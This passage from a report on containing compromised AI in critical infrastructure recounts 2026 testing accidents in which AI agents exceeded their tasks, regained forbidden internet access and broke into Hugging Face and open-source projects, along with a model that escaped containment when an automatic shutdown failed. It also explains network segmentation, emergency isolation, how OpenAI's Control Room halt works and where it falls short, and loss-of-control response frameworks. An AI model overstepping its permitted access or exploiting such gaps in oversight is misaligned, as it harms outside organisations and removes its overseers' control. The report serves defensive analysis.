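Zero Energy has no plant equipment, and the 3 of 10 result from May appears to be the latest published for the industrial range. The evidence on control of physical processes is therefore older and weaker than the evidence on office networks, apart from the October laboratory tests in which agents moved real equipment. Each range also represents a single organisation, so tests on them cannot show whether an agent could cross from one company to another. Two accidents in July 2026 provided better evidence on that question.

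### Two accidents during testing

Both accidents happened while researchers were testing how well AI agents could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test, so the agents count as compromised AI even though nobody had hijacked them.

The first case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents crossed links that relied on trust in a shared internal service and in stored credentials. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

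In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Forlini adds that they broke into four accounts on four publicly available services in total. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but the rest were enough to breach its servers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products.

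An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, ten days after the intrusion began, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. One team had already seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' behaviour was. They removed the access they knew about and let testing resume, but the agents had regained internet access by 8 July. After the July alert, OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

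The second accident happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July, when agents tried to exploit the trust that open-source projects place in outside contributors. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, although most of the activity came from one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

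The most serious attempts failed, in one case because the person reviewing a proposed change rejected it. Some actions had a limited effect, but AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the first action. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

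In both cases, most of the delay came before anyone realised what was happening. Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators should measure response time from the first unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people spend checking an alert and deciding what to do. By that measure, AISI's response took up to three days, although the shutdown took less than an hour. OpenAI's took at least ten days, or about eight weeks counting from the first signs in May.

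The accidents are also some of the best evidence of how organisations grant authority to agents. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but gave them a shared service that could reach it. Both organisations specialise in AI, so utilities are unlikely to be consistently more careful.

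Agents in separate runs also used one another's work, which neither organisation had intended. Giving copies of a model separate permissions therefore does not always keep them fully independent. If a company runs ten agents with different narrow permissions, and the agents can leave information where the others will find it, together they may have wider access than any one of them was meant to have.

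Both organisations had reduced the models' safeguards and set very difficult tasks, and mistakes in some of AISI's instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. A utility's maintenance agent would rarely face such conditions. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. But newer models may not behave better. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

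### Who chooses the targets?

Criminals and other attackers now use agents deliberately. The FBI notice of 5 December describes campaigns that are largely automated, from surveying a target to stealing its data. The notice calls the technology "super intelligence", but it describes attackers using AI agents, not a machine that surpasses people at everything.

Much of the FBI's advice concerns the couplings that agents use. Attackers increasingly take over machine credentials, whose activity blends in with normal business. The FBI therefore recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only one task. It also recommends that companies automate basic containment, such as revoking a stolen credential or isolating a machine, and have staff review the decision afterwards. This reverses the usual order, in which a person decides first, and will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

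People probably still choose the victims in these campaigns. The FBI notice refers throughout to "threat actors" who use AI tools, and in Monterrey a person chose the organisations, though the AI picked out a server. But the notice does not explain how the attackers select their targets, and someone who tells an agent to look for any weak organisation leaves much of the choice to the agent.

The July accidents are a clearer exception because nobody at OpenAI selected Hugging Face as a target. The agents went there looking for answers to their test, and AISI's agents also found their own targets while trying to complete a task. So people often choose an agent's targets, but they don't have to. This matters for containment because investigators often predict an intruder's next move from its motives, and an agent trying to pass a test may enter a company that no spy or criminal would have had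 reason to attack.

### Several organisations, but not several sectors

An AI acting against its operators' instructions has therefore crossed from one organisation into others and run commands there. The objection that only human attackers had done this outside a laboratory, reasonable at the start of the year, no longer holds. The AI crossed through ordinary business links and did not need a power cut or any other loss of service.

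There is no known case of an AI controlling systems in several infrastructure sectors at once. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the other services all belong to the computing industry, and AISI's agents targeted open-source software and the people who maintain it. The campaigns in the FBI notice reached several sectors, but an attacker can break into a hospital and later a water company without controlling both at once or using the first to enter the second.

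It is unclear how reassuring this is. The agents in July were looking for test answers and had no reason to take control of a pumping station, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that they couldn't have. But each further step would have met obstacles they did not face, including unfamiliar equipment, separate safety systems and staff who can operate a plant by hand. Hugging Face serves many organisations, but the intrusion is not known to have given the agents control of those organisations' own systems.

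Part of the question could be tested safely in a cyber range with two simulated companies from different sectors that share only a supplier, each with its own security team. If agents regularly crossed from one company to the other before either team could respond, the case for limiting what suppliers' agents can do would be much stronger.

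## Dividing networks: what segmentation stops and what it misses

In both of the July accidents, AI agents reached outside organisations through connections that their operators had given them. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts what may pass between them, is the usual way to stop an intruder moving between systems. It works quite well against a compromised AI, because a blocked connection stays blocked however much the AI knows about the equipment behind it. But companies leave some connections open because they need them, and segmentation does much less to stop an AI from using those.

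### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers often describe an industrial network using the Purdue levels, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s for planning computerised factories. Level 0 is the physical process, such as water moving through a pump. Level 1 contains the sensors and controllers, level 2 the operators' screens, and level 3 the systems that run the whole site, including its store of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks.

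In a strict design, each level communicates only with the levels next to it. A pump's running hours can still reach the maintenance planners, one level at a time, but an office computer can't contact the pump's controller directly. Each handover needs equipment and somebody to maintain it. The design also fits some newer products badly, since a sensor that reports straight to its manufacturer's cloud service skips the levels between them. The levels separate a plant from its office but not from other plants. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant came in over a private network that the plant shared with other energy sites.

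Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, a company groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and allows communication between zones only over controlled paths, called conduits. In a water company, the pumps might form one zone and the equipment that adds chlorine another, with stricter limits because a wrong dose could harm people. A conduit from the pumps to the site's records could let readings out and block everything else. The standards grade protection from level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against attackers with extensive resources.

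Most of the work in dividing a plant's network is finding out which connections the plant needs. A firewall that blocks a necessary message can stop production, and some necessary connections are used only once a year. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, treats fixed rules about which addresses and services may communicate as the minimum between zones. More advanced firewalls inspect the commands themselves, so they can allow a request to read a valve's position but block a request to change it. If the traffic is encrypted, such a firewall has to decrypt it first, so an intruder who took over the firewall might be able to read or alter everything that passed through.

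### Buffer zones and one-way links

A buffer zone, also called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, is a small network placed between the office and the plant so that nobody outside has a direct connection to the plant. The plant sends a copy of its readings to a server in the buffer zone, and office staff consult the copy. An outside engineer who needs to work on the plant's equipment connects to a gateway in the buffer zone, which checks who the engineer is and relays the session.

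NCSC also recommends that the plant's own equipment start every connection, so that the plant doesn't have to accept connections from outside. This reduces the number of places an intruder can try, but traffic still flows both ways, because replies come back over the same connection and may contain commands. The company has to run duplicate servers and keep the gateway up to date, since the gateway is exposed to the outside and the plant trusts it.

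A data diode physically limits traffic to one direction. In a typical design, one side has only a light transmitter and the other only a receiver. Readings and security logs can leave the plant, but nothing can come back. Unlike a login gateway, a diode blocks even an intruder who has a valid administrator password.

Diodes are inconvenient because data can cross them in only one direction. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, and remote repairs and software updates cannot come in over the same link. If the company adds an ordinary connection for these, an intruder can try that instead. NCSC warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions with software to coordinate them, which recreates a two-way link. A diode also controls only the direction of data, not its accuracy, so a compromised AI inside the plant could still send false readings to the office.

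### Checking each connection

Older networks usually trust a computer because of where it is. Once an intruder controls one machine in a zone, it may be able to contact all the others there. Microsegmentation makes the zones much smaller, sometimes down to a single device, and its more advanced forms check each connection separately. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) describes the process roughly as follows:

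1. A person or program asks to use a system, and an enforcement point intercepts the request.
2. The enforcement point sends the details to a decision point.
3. The decision point applies the company's rules. It may consider who is asking, which device they are using, where it is and whether it has its security updates.
4. The enforcement point allows or refuses the connection, and may check again while it is open.

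A login with valid credentials might still be refused if it comes from an unfamiliar device at three in the morning. The rules can be simpler in a plant. In one of NCSC's examples, a sensor is allowed to communicate with its own controller and nothing else in the zone.

Segmentation takes more work as the number of rules grows. CISA says that small segments are harder to design and maintain than large ones, and that software changes may require rule changes. It advises companies to convert one application or site at a time, and suggests first running new rules in a mode that reports violations without blocking them, so that staff find forgotten connections before the rules cut them off. Some segmentation products need a small program on every device. Old plant controllers often can't run one, so the company has to put the checks in the network around them.

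Neither CISA nor NCSC thinks that one boundary is enough, but they seem to disagree about how much to rely on the outer one. CISA describes protection that concentrates on the outer perimeter as "no longer effective", whereas NCSC regards the boundary as the primary defence for plants whose equipment is difficult to update or replace. The difference is mostly about the equipment. An office laptop can have its own security software and prove its identity, while a 20-year-old pump controller may accept any command that reaches it.

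A less obvious weakness of microsegmentation is its central management. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, and CISA advises companies to look for ways to manage all their rules centrally. This makes mistakes easier to find, but someone who controlled the management plane could open every segment at once, without defeating each check individually.

### Three boundaries and one shared account

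Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared point of control matters. Suppose an intruder has to cross three boundaries to get from an office computer to a pump, and has a 0.1 probability of crossing each. If the boundaries are independent, the probability of crossing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Now suppose one administrator account opens all three boundaries, and the intruder has a 5% chance of obtaining it. In the other 95% of cases, the intruder still has to cross the boundaries one by one. The total probability of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is about 50 times as high as it would be without the shared account.

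| Arrangement | Calculation | Probability of reaching the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent boundaries | 0.1³ | 0.001 |
| Three boundaries and a shared account | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | 0.051 |
| Four boundaries and a shared account | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁴ | 0.050 |
| Three boundaries, with the shared account half as easy to obtain | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.1³ | 0.026 |
| Two independent boundaries | 0.1² | 0.01 |

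Once a company has a few reasonable boundaries, their independence matters more than their number. In this example, adding a fourth boundary barely reduces the risk, while making the shared account harder to steal halves it. Two boundaries with separate accounts are about five times safer than three with a shared one. The numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values.

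Boundaries can also fail together without sharing an account. If one intruder in ten is skilled enough to cross all three boundaries and the other nine can't cross any, each boundary stops 90% of intruders on its own. The three together also stop 90%, rather than the 99.9% they would stop if they failed independently. This is a particular concern with AI because a model that can defeat one firewall can probably defeat others of the same make and configuration.

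Companies can make boundaries more independent by using different administrator accounts, login systems and kinds of barrier for each one. A password check followed by a data diode is a good combination, because nothing that helps an intruder get past the first helps with the second.

But variety means that staff have to understand more products, and they make more mistakes with unfamiliar ones. For remote access, NCSC recommends that all outside suppliers use one well-protected gateway, because separate arrangements are harder to monitor. A sensible compromise is probably to use the same type of gateway at every site but give each site its own credentials. Staff at ten sites would then have only one design to learn, and no single account would give access to all ten.

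### Boundaries on paper and in use

American government assessments show what can go wrong with these designs. In a red-team assessment, an organisation invites specialists to attack its systems as a real intruder would. In a threat hunt, investigators look for signs that an intruder is already inside. Each of the three assessments below covered one organisation.

| Assessment | What it found | What held |
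|---|---|---|
| Red team, published 2023 | The team moved between several distant sites | A second login check |
| Red team, published 2024 | The buffer zone was not properly separated from the internal network | The team found no path to the plant network |
| Threat hunt, published 2025 | Ordinary office accounts could reach the plant's control network | The investigators found no sign of an intruder |

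According to CISA (2023), the organisation in the first assessment was large and had mature security, so distance between sites and general competence were not enough to protect it. Comeau (2023), in *What CISA Learned After Conducting a Red Team Assessment*, reports that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, helped to stop the team going further. The second check was independent of the password, so a stolen password did not satisfy it.

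CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the second assessment, which lasted about three months and included a close match to the shared account in the arithmetic. The organisation had divided its network, but a single management server could reach across the divisions and gave the team access to six sensitive business systems in six separate address ranges. The organisation's staff did notice unusual use of an administrator key. CISA adds that in a real intrusion they would have had to shut the server down, with significant effects on the business.

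The plant network fared better. The team found no path to it in three months, though that doesn't prove there was none. The team could also alter data from plant equipment, and CISA (2024) reports that it compromised an operator's dashboard for plant systems, so it might have been able to mislead the staff.

In the threat hunt, CISA and the US Coast Guard (2025) found that the organisation had misconfigured the boundary between its office and plant networks. It had designated gateway machines for reaching the plant but had not given them the extra protection and monitoring they needed. Many of its workstations shared administrator accounts with identical passwords. The hunt found no sign of an intruder, but the organisation kept too few records for a complete search, so the hunt could have missed one.

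In two of the three cases, a boundary existed but did not separate what it was supposed to. Three organisations are too few to estimate a national rate, and these three may have taken security more seriously than most, since they had invited the investigators in. CISA and USCG note that several of the problems matched what the Coast Guard had found in similar work elsewhere, so the 2025 case was probably not an isolated one.

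Some sites have no network boundary at all. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* describes attackers reaching plant controls through minimally secured internet connections. The agencies consider these attackers less sophisticated than state hacking groups and their attacks less damaging. The success of even these attackers suggests that basic separation would still prevent a good deal of harm.

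Better statistics are scarce. The US energy regulator's staff publish lessons from their audits of power companies, but these describe types of fault without giving the share of companies that had each one. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring and gives no sample size, and its customers may not be typical. The figure also covers only the ability to notice an intruder and doesn't measure whether the boundaries work. An unmonitored boundary is still hard to trust, though, because a wrong setting may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it.

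### What the rules require

The most detailed binding rules apply to the North American power grid. NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, which makes them mandatory. The standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact. Companies must maintain an electronic security perimeter around the more important systems. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* defines this perimeter as the logical border around a system's connected devices.

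For years the standards focused on keeping unauthorised users outside the network perimeter. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that this left a gap, because suppliers and staff with authorised access were trusted once inside. The new standard requires companies to monitor traffic within the perimeter, look for unusual activity and protect the records from tampering. This is useful for containing a compromised AI, which may well start with authorised access.

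FERC also found the first version too narrow. Firewalls, login gateways and door-access systems can sit outside the perimeter, and an intruder who took one over could enter "as a trusted communication". NERC's *Project 2025-02 Technical Rationale* (2025) describes how its drafters wrote these systems into the monitoring requirement. According to Dragos, FERC approved the wider version in August 2026. Control centres must monitor inside their perimeters from October 2028 and cover their access systems a year later. The last medium-impact sites have until October 2031. AI agents improved quickly in tests on simulated networks during 2026, so the threat may change a great deal before the rules take full effect.

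Most of the grid's control systems are in the low-impact class, which has fewer rules. FERC acknowledges in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) that a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more harm than the class suggests. The attacks on about 30 small sites in Poland on one day support this. The order adds checks on remote users, protection for their login details and detection of malicious traffic.

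Two members of the public wanted FERC to go further. Michael Ravnitzky asked it to require segmentation or an equivalent protection, and Tammer Haddad argued that detecting an intruder is of little use without a duty to respond. FERC approved the standard unchanged. It considered NERC's focus on access and detection reasonable and pointed out that companies already need plans for responding to incidents, but it encouraged NERC to work on response times in future guidance. Haddad's objection seems stronger now, because an AI agent can do much of its work before a slow response begins.

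The standards also exclude local distribution facilities, because the law behind them covers only the transmission grid and the power stations that support it. The Ukrainian companies that lost control of their circuit breakers in 2015 were local distributors, so much of the equivalent American equipment would fall outside the standards.

A company can run virtual machines from different zones on one physical server, and whoever manages the server may then be able to reach all of those zones. FERC approved 11 standards in March to deal with this (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). Companies can choose whether to use virtual machines (FERC, 2026). Those that do will have to extend their security rules to the shared hardware and its management interfaces, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment*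 (2026). The people who administer the hardware will also need training and background checks. Dragos gives the effective date as 1 July 2028.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, is broader and less specific. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health, transport and digital infrastructure. They must take security measures in proportion to their cyber risk, including access control and attention to their suppliers' security. The directive mentions network segmentation as an example of basic good practice but leaves most organisations to decide how to do it. A more detailed EU regulation from 2024 requires segmentation for cloud companies, managed service providers and some other digital businesses. Member states had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, and many were late.

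The CISA and NCSC documents are guidance. A 2022 White House memorandum separately requires US federal agencies to isolate their systems from one another, and CISA wrote its document partly to help them do so. NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. It also warns that a design approved by a regulator may be weaker than a company needs, in which case the company should add its own protections.

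These rules and guides all deal mainly with how each organisation protects itself. None appears to limit how many organisations a supplier can access with one account. A power company and a water company could each satisfy its regulator and still let the same contractor log in with the same credential.

### What passes through permitted channels

Segmentation works best between a company's office and plant networks. Little traffic needs to pass between them, often just readings going out and occasional maintenance coming in, so the company can block nearly everything else. Plant traffic is also repetitive, which makes an unusual command easier to notice. Many of the failures in the American assessments occurred because companies implemented a sound design badly, which they can fix with existing methods.

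Segmentation is much weaker against a stolen login or token, which a boundary will accept unless something else about the request looks wrong. Checking every connection does not solve this if all the checks rely on one login provider, because an attacker with the provider's signing key could forge logins that pass every check, much like the shared account in the arithmetic.

Software updates get through because the company has set its firewall to allow them. Segmentation can still limit the damage from a harmful update, for example by letting the updated program contact only the few servers it needs. Remote management tools are harder to confine because their purpose is to reach many machines.

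A cloud customer can use segmentation to separate its web server from its database, but this does not protect against someone who controls the provider's management plane and can rewrite the boundaries.

AI connectors may be the hardest to handle because the risk often depends on what a message means. A firewall can check that an agent is allowed to contact the maintenance system and that its request has the right format, but not whether the agent is ordering a repair because a pump is worn or because a supplier's email contained hidden instructions. Blocking the connection would remove the danger, but it would also stop the agent from doing the work it was installed to do.

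Two NCSC principles, not written specifically for AI, could narrow the problem. The first is that systems that monitor or analyse a plant should not be able to control it directly. An AI that looks for worn pumps could therefore work from the copied readings in the buffer zone and have no route to the pumps. The second, which NCSC calls "browse down", is that a device used to administer a system should be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. An agent that reads email from strangers would fail that test for almost any plant. Companies that follow these principles would have to give up some of the convenience of having one AI read email, diagnose faults and adjust equipment.

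## Cutting connections in an emergency

Segmentation leaves open the connections that a company needs for everyday work. If an AI agent starts to misuse one of these connections, operators may have to close the connection immediately and run the plant without it. Engineers call this isolation, and several governments now want infrastructure companies to prepare for it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wants operators to be able to cut vital plant systems off from every other network for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. The American agency CISA launched a similar initiative, CI Fortify, in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes its aim as operating without reliable telecommunications, internet access,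 suppliers or service providers. According to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named the increasing speed of AI as one of the agency's main concerns.

The purpose of cutting connections in an emergency is to keep services running, as the American Hospital Association tells its members (AHA, 2026). Colonial Pipeline didn't have the option of keeping its service running in 2021, when it shut down its own pipeline because it couldn't tell how far the intruders had got.

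### Knowing what to cut and who may cut it

*CI Fortify* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with international partners in July, gives the fullest instructions. Operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service and how much of that service their most critical customers need, for example in megawatts or gallons a day. They then record every connection to those systems, including suppliers' emergency access, private cloud services and links to other utilities.

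Some dependencies are easy to miss. A plant may get its clock time, login checks or digital certificates from the office network, and its equipment might run normally for days after being disconnected, until a certificate expires. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one or two may not reveal everything they rely on. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan.

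Operators don't have to cut everything at once. The agencies give an example of a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps:

1. Stop staff outside the premises from reaching plant systems.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all connections between plant systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other plants and utilities.
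5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each step. It would probably need to name someone on every shift who can order a disconnection without asking permission, because an alarm at three in the morning may need a response before anyone can meet. Grid dispatchers and neighbouring utilities may rely on the plant's data, so they also have to plan for losing it.

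Unplugging dedicated equipment cuts a connection more reliably than changing a setting. Software can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, but someone who controls the management plane can rejoin them, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts such divisions only as an interim measure. Companies with widely scattered sites often have to use a telephone carrier's lines and can't physically separate their networks. The agency tells them to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt their traffic with dedicated devices. After any cut, staff should keep testing whether messages can get across.

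Cutting a plant's outside links works best if the compromised AI runs somewhere else. Suppose a utility's maintenance agent uses a model hosted by a cloud company. Cutting the links separates the agent from its model, so it can't choose any further steps. But an AI that runs on the plant's own computers would still be connected to the pumps, and outside specialists who might help remove it would lose their connection to the plant. The operators would also have to identify and shut down the computers the AI runs on.

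### Norsk Hydro and the cost of working by hand

In March 2019, ransomware spread through the internal network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company that also generates hydroelectric power. The network connected about 170 sites in 40 countries. The company had to disconnect its plants with little warning. It told employees to leave their computers off and switched to manual operation wherever it could.

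Smelters and power stations kept close to normal production, though with more manual work. Output at the business that shapes aluminium into parts for buildings and vehicles fell to roughly half in the first days, partly because plants had lost their connection to the systems that held orders and production data. Workers used printed copies where they had them, and some retired employees came back to help.

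Norsk Hydro refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. It estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner, or about $65 to $75 million, in the first half of 2019 alone. The malware isn't known to have spread to its customers, so isolation and manual work seem to have confined a serious intrusion to one company and saved much of its production.

A utility might find it harder than an aluminium company to operate with its connections cut. An aluminium company can deliver some orders late, but a water company can't make up for a day without water by supplying more later. Staffing is another problem, particularly at sites that are normally unattended. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, so 30 unattended substations would need around 150. Few companies could find that many trained people for three months,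 although they might manage with crews who visit each site in turn.

### Reconnecting safely

Isolation also creates risks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates, that staff see less of what is happening outside, and that people will carry files in on removable drives, which may be infected. A data diode could let readings leave the plant during isolation if engineers have designed and tested it properly.

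Restoring a link is safe only if the intruder is gone from both ends. Operators would need clean copies of their software, new credentials and some way to check the systems they are reconnecting to. It also makes sense to restore connections one at a time, starting with those that only carry readings out, so that if the intruder returns, staff can tell which one let it in. In July, OpenAI resumed testing too early, and its agents soon got back online.

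### Hours to decide, seconds to act

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took about 17,600 actions in roughly five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. That pace is useful for estimating how much an intruder could attempt while people decide what to do.

OpenAI has since shortened its own response. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule from August under which the company halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. This default is sensible because the process stops if staff are undecided, but it depends on the shutdown working. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model gained forbidden access to an outside service on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged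 it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene.

| Response | Measured from | Time | Actions possible at July's pace |
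|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Decision to stop a job | Up to 35 seconds | 1 or 2 |
| OpenAI's August rule | Alert | 30 minutes | About 70 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Alert | Less than an hour | Up to about 140 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Acknowledgement of the alert | About 2.5 hours | About 360 |
| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | Warning from a customer | 8 days | About 28,000 |

The number of actions is only a rough guide to harm, since copying a powerful credential may take just one. The table also leaves out the time before anyone noticed a problem, which was ten days in OpenAI's July case, so a faster halt is worth much less without faster detection.

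Control Room makes the last stage very quick, but the decision before it can still be slow. A developer can stop its own experiment without asking anyone. A utility may have to consult its suppliers and the grid operator, and a government may first have to establish who is responsible and what the law allows. Their decisions would normally take days, and even a few hours would be fast. Setting triggers in advance is the main way to avoid this delay, though it causes some unnecessary disconnections.

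### Why a developer's halt doesn't reach everything

Control Room works by refusing to let a model continue. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes the process:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
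3. The job next asks one of OpenAI's computers to produce more output.
4. That computer checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all the requests it governs until it is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

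These steps stop a model only on computers that check with Control Room. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them can run on any computer that is powerful enough. A computer outside OpenAI's control would not check with Control Room, so a halt order would not stop a copy running there.

If an agent has copied a water company's login to another computer, halting the agent does not stop the login from working. The water company or its login provider has to revoke it. Until then, an ordinary program the agent left behind could use it without further help from the model. Halting the agent also does not close a valve it has already opened. The developer would therefore have to warn every organisation the agent might have reached, and each of them would have to act. The warning would be much more useful if the developer had kept a record of the credentials the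 agent could use.

Refusing everything when the halt system fails suits research, where a needless stop wastes only time and computing power. The same design would be dangerous at a water treatment works that relied on an AI to add chlorine, unless simpler controls or staff could take over immediately.

### Exercises that begin after the AI has spread

If an AI controlled systems in several sectors, it might not be enough for its developer to halt it or for a single utility to carry out its isolation plan. Several recent publications discuss how governments should respond, but they cover this in much more detail than how the AI would gain that control.

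*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise at the American research organisation RAND. The exercise ran four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

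In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

Participants found that their choices depended heavily on who was responsible for the attack. They wanted to deter China from further aggression if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help with containment if a rogue AI had done so. Preparing for both at once would be very hard. Participants also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

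In all four runs, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down computer-controlled equipment on a wide scale. They preferred to disconnect only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems, but had no good list of these and no ready way to coordinate with the companies that owned them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into equipment. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet services they needed to organise a response.

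The exercises assume that the AI already controls power, water, vehicles and factories, so they give no evidence that an AI could spread this way. Smith and colleagues chose a severe case to find out what officials would need. The best evidence from the exercises is about decision-making, because even people with relevant experience, given a briefing and a list of options, lacked basic information about what they could switch off. Four short exercises can't show how a real government would behave, but officials would presumably lack the same information in a real crisis.

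*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, focuses on the stage before such a crisis. Loss of control here means that human oversight no longer adequately restrains an autonomous AI. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend regular drills, agreed rules for escalation and better tracking of computing resources.

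They start from the coupling between AI and infrastructure, reasoning that AI is becoming more embedded in essential services. Their argument is mainly about gaps in detection and escalation, and it holds even if an AI never gets beyond one sector. OpenAI's slow response in July supports this argument fairly directly.

### Using an AI's own dependencies against it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more detailed framework for the worst cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes cases where an AI deliberately resists control from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

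Accidents call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market during a crash. Operators can reset them once they have broken the link that caused the problem. A hostile AI would adapt to such measures, so the framework proposes a ladder of deliberate steps that authorities maintain until they have verified that the threat has gone:

| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Likely disruption |
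|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Up to one facility |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Many organisations |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions of people |

Gruetzemacher argues that people could contain an AI operating on a global scale by withholding the services it would need, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. This reverses the usual concern about infrastructure, because the AI is the customer that loses service. The argument is strongest for electricity and computing, which every AI needs. Robots and factories matter only to an AI that has to maintain its own equipment, and a small AI might keep running for a long time on ordinary computers with their own power.

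The framework gives less detail on how an AI would come to control several sectors. It treats how deeply an AI is embedded in infrastructure as varying between scenarios, and matches responses to that depth. The lower steps on the ladder require that authorities can still reach and control the infrastructure the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that authorities would need to check this, because a capable AI might have spread to consumer devices or other places they can't easily shut down.

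Containment alone wouldn't be enough, because dormant copies of the AI could restart once the power or network came back. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate task to complete before anyone relaxes the restrictions. A single plant faces the same problem when it reconnects, but here there would be far more machines to check while a population waits for electricity.

### The case for disconnecting the internet, and the case against

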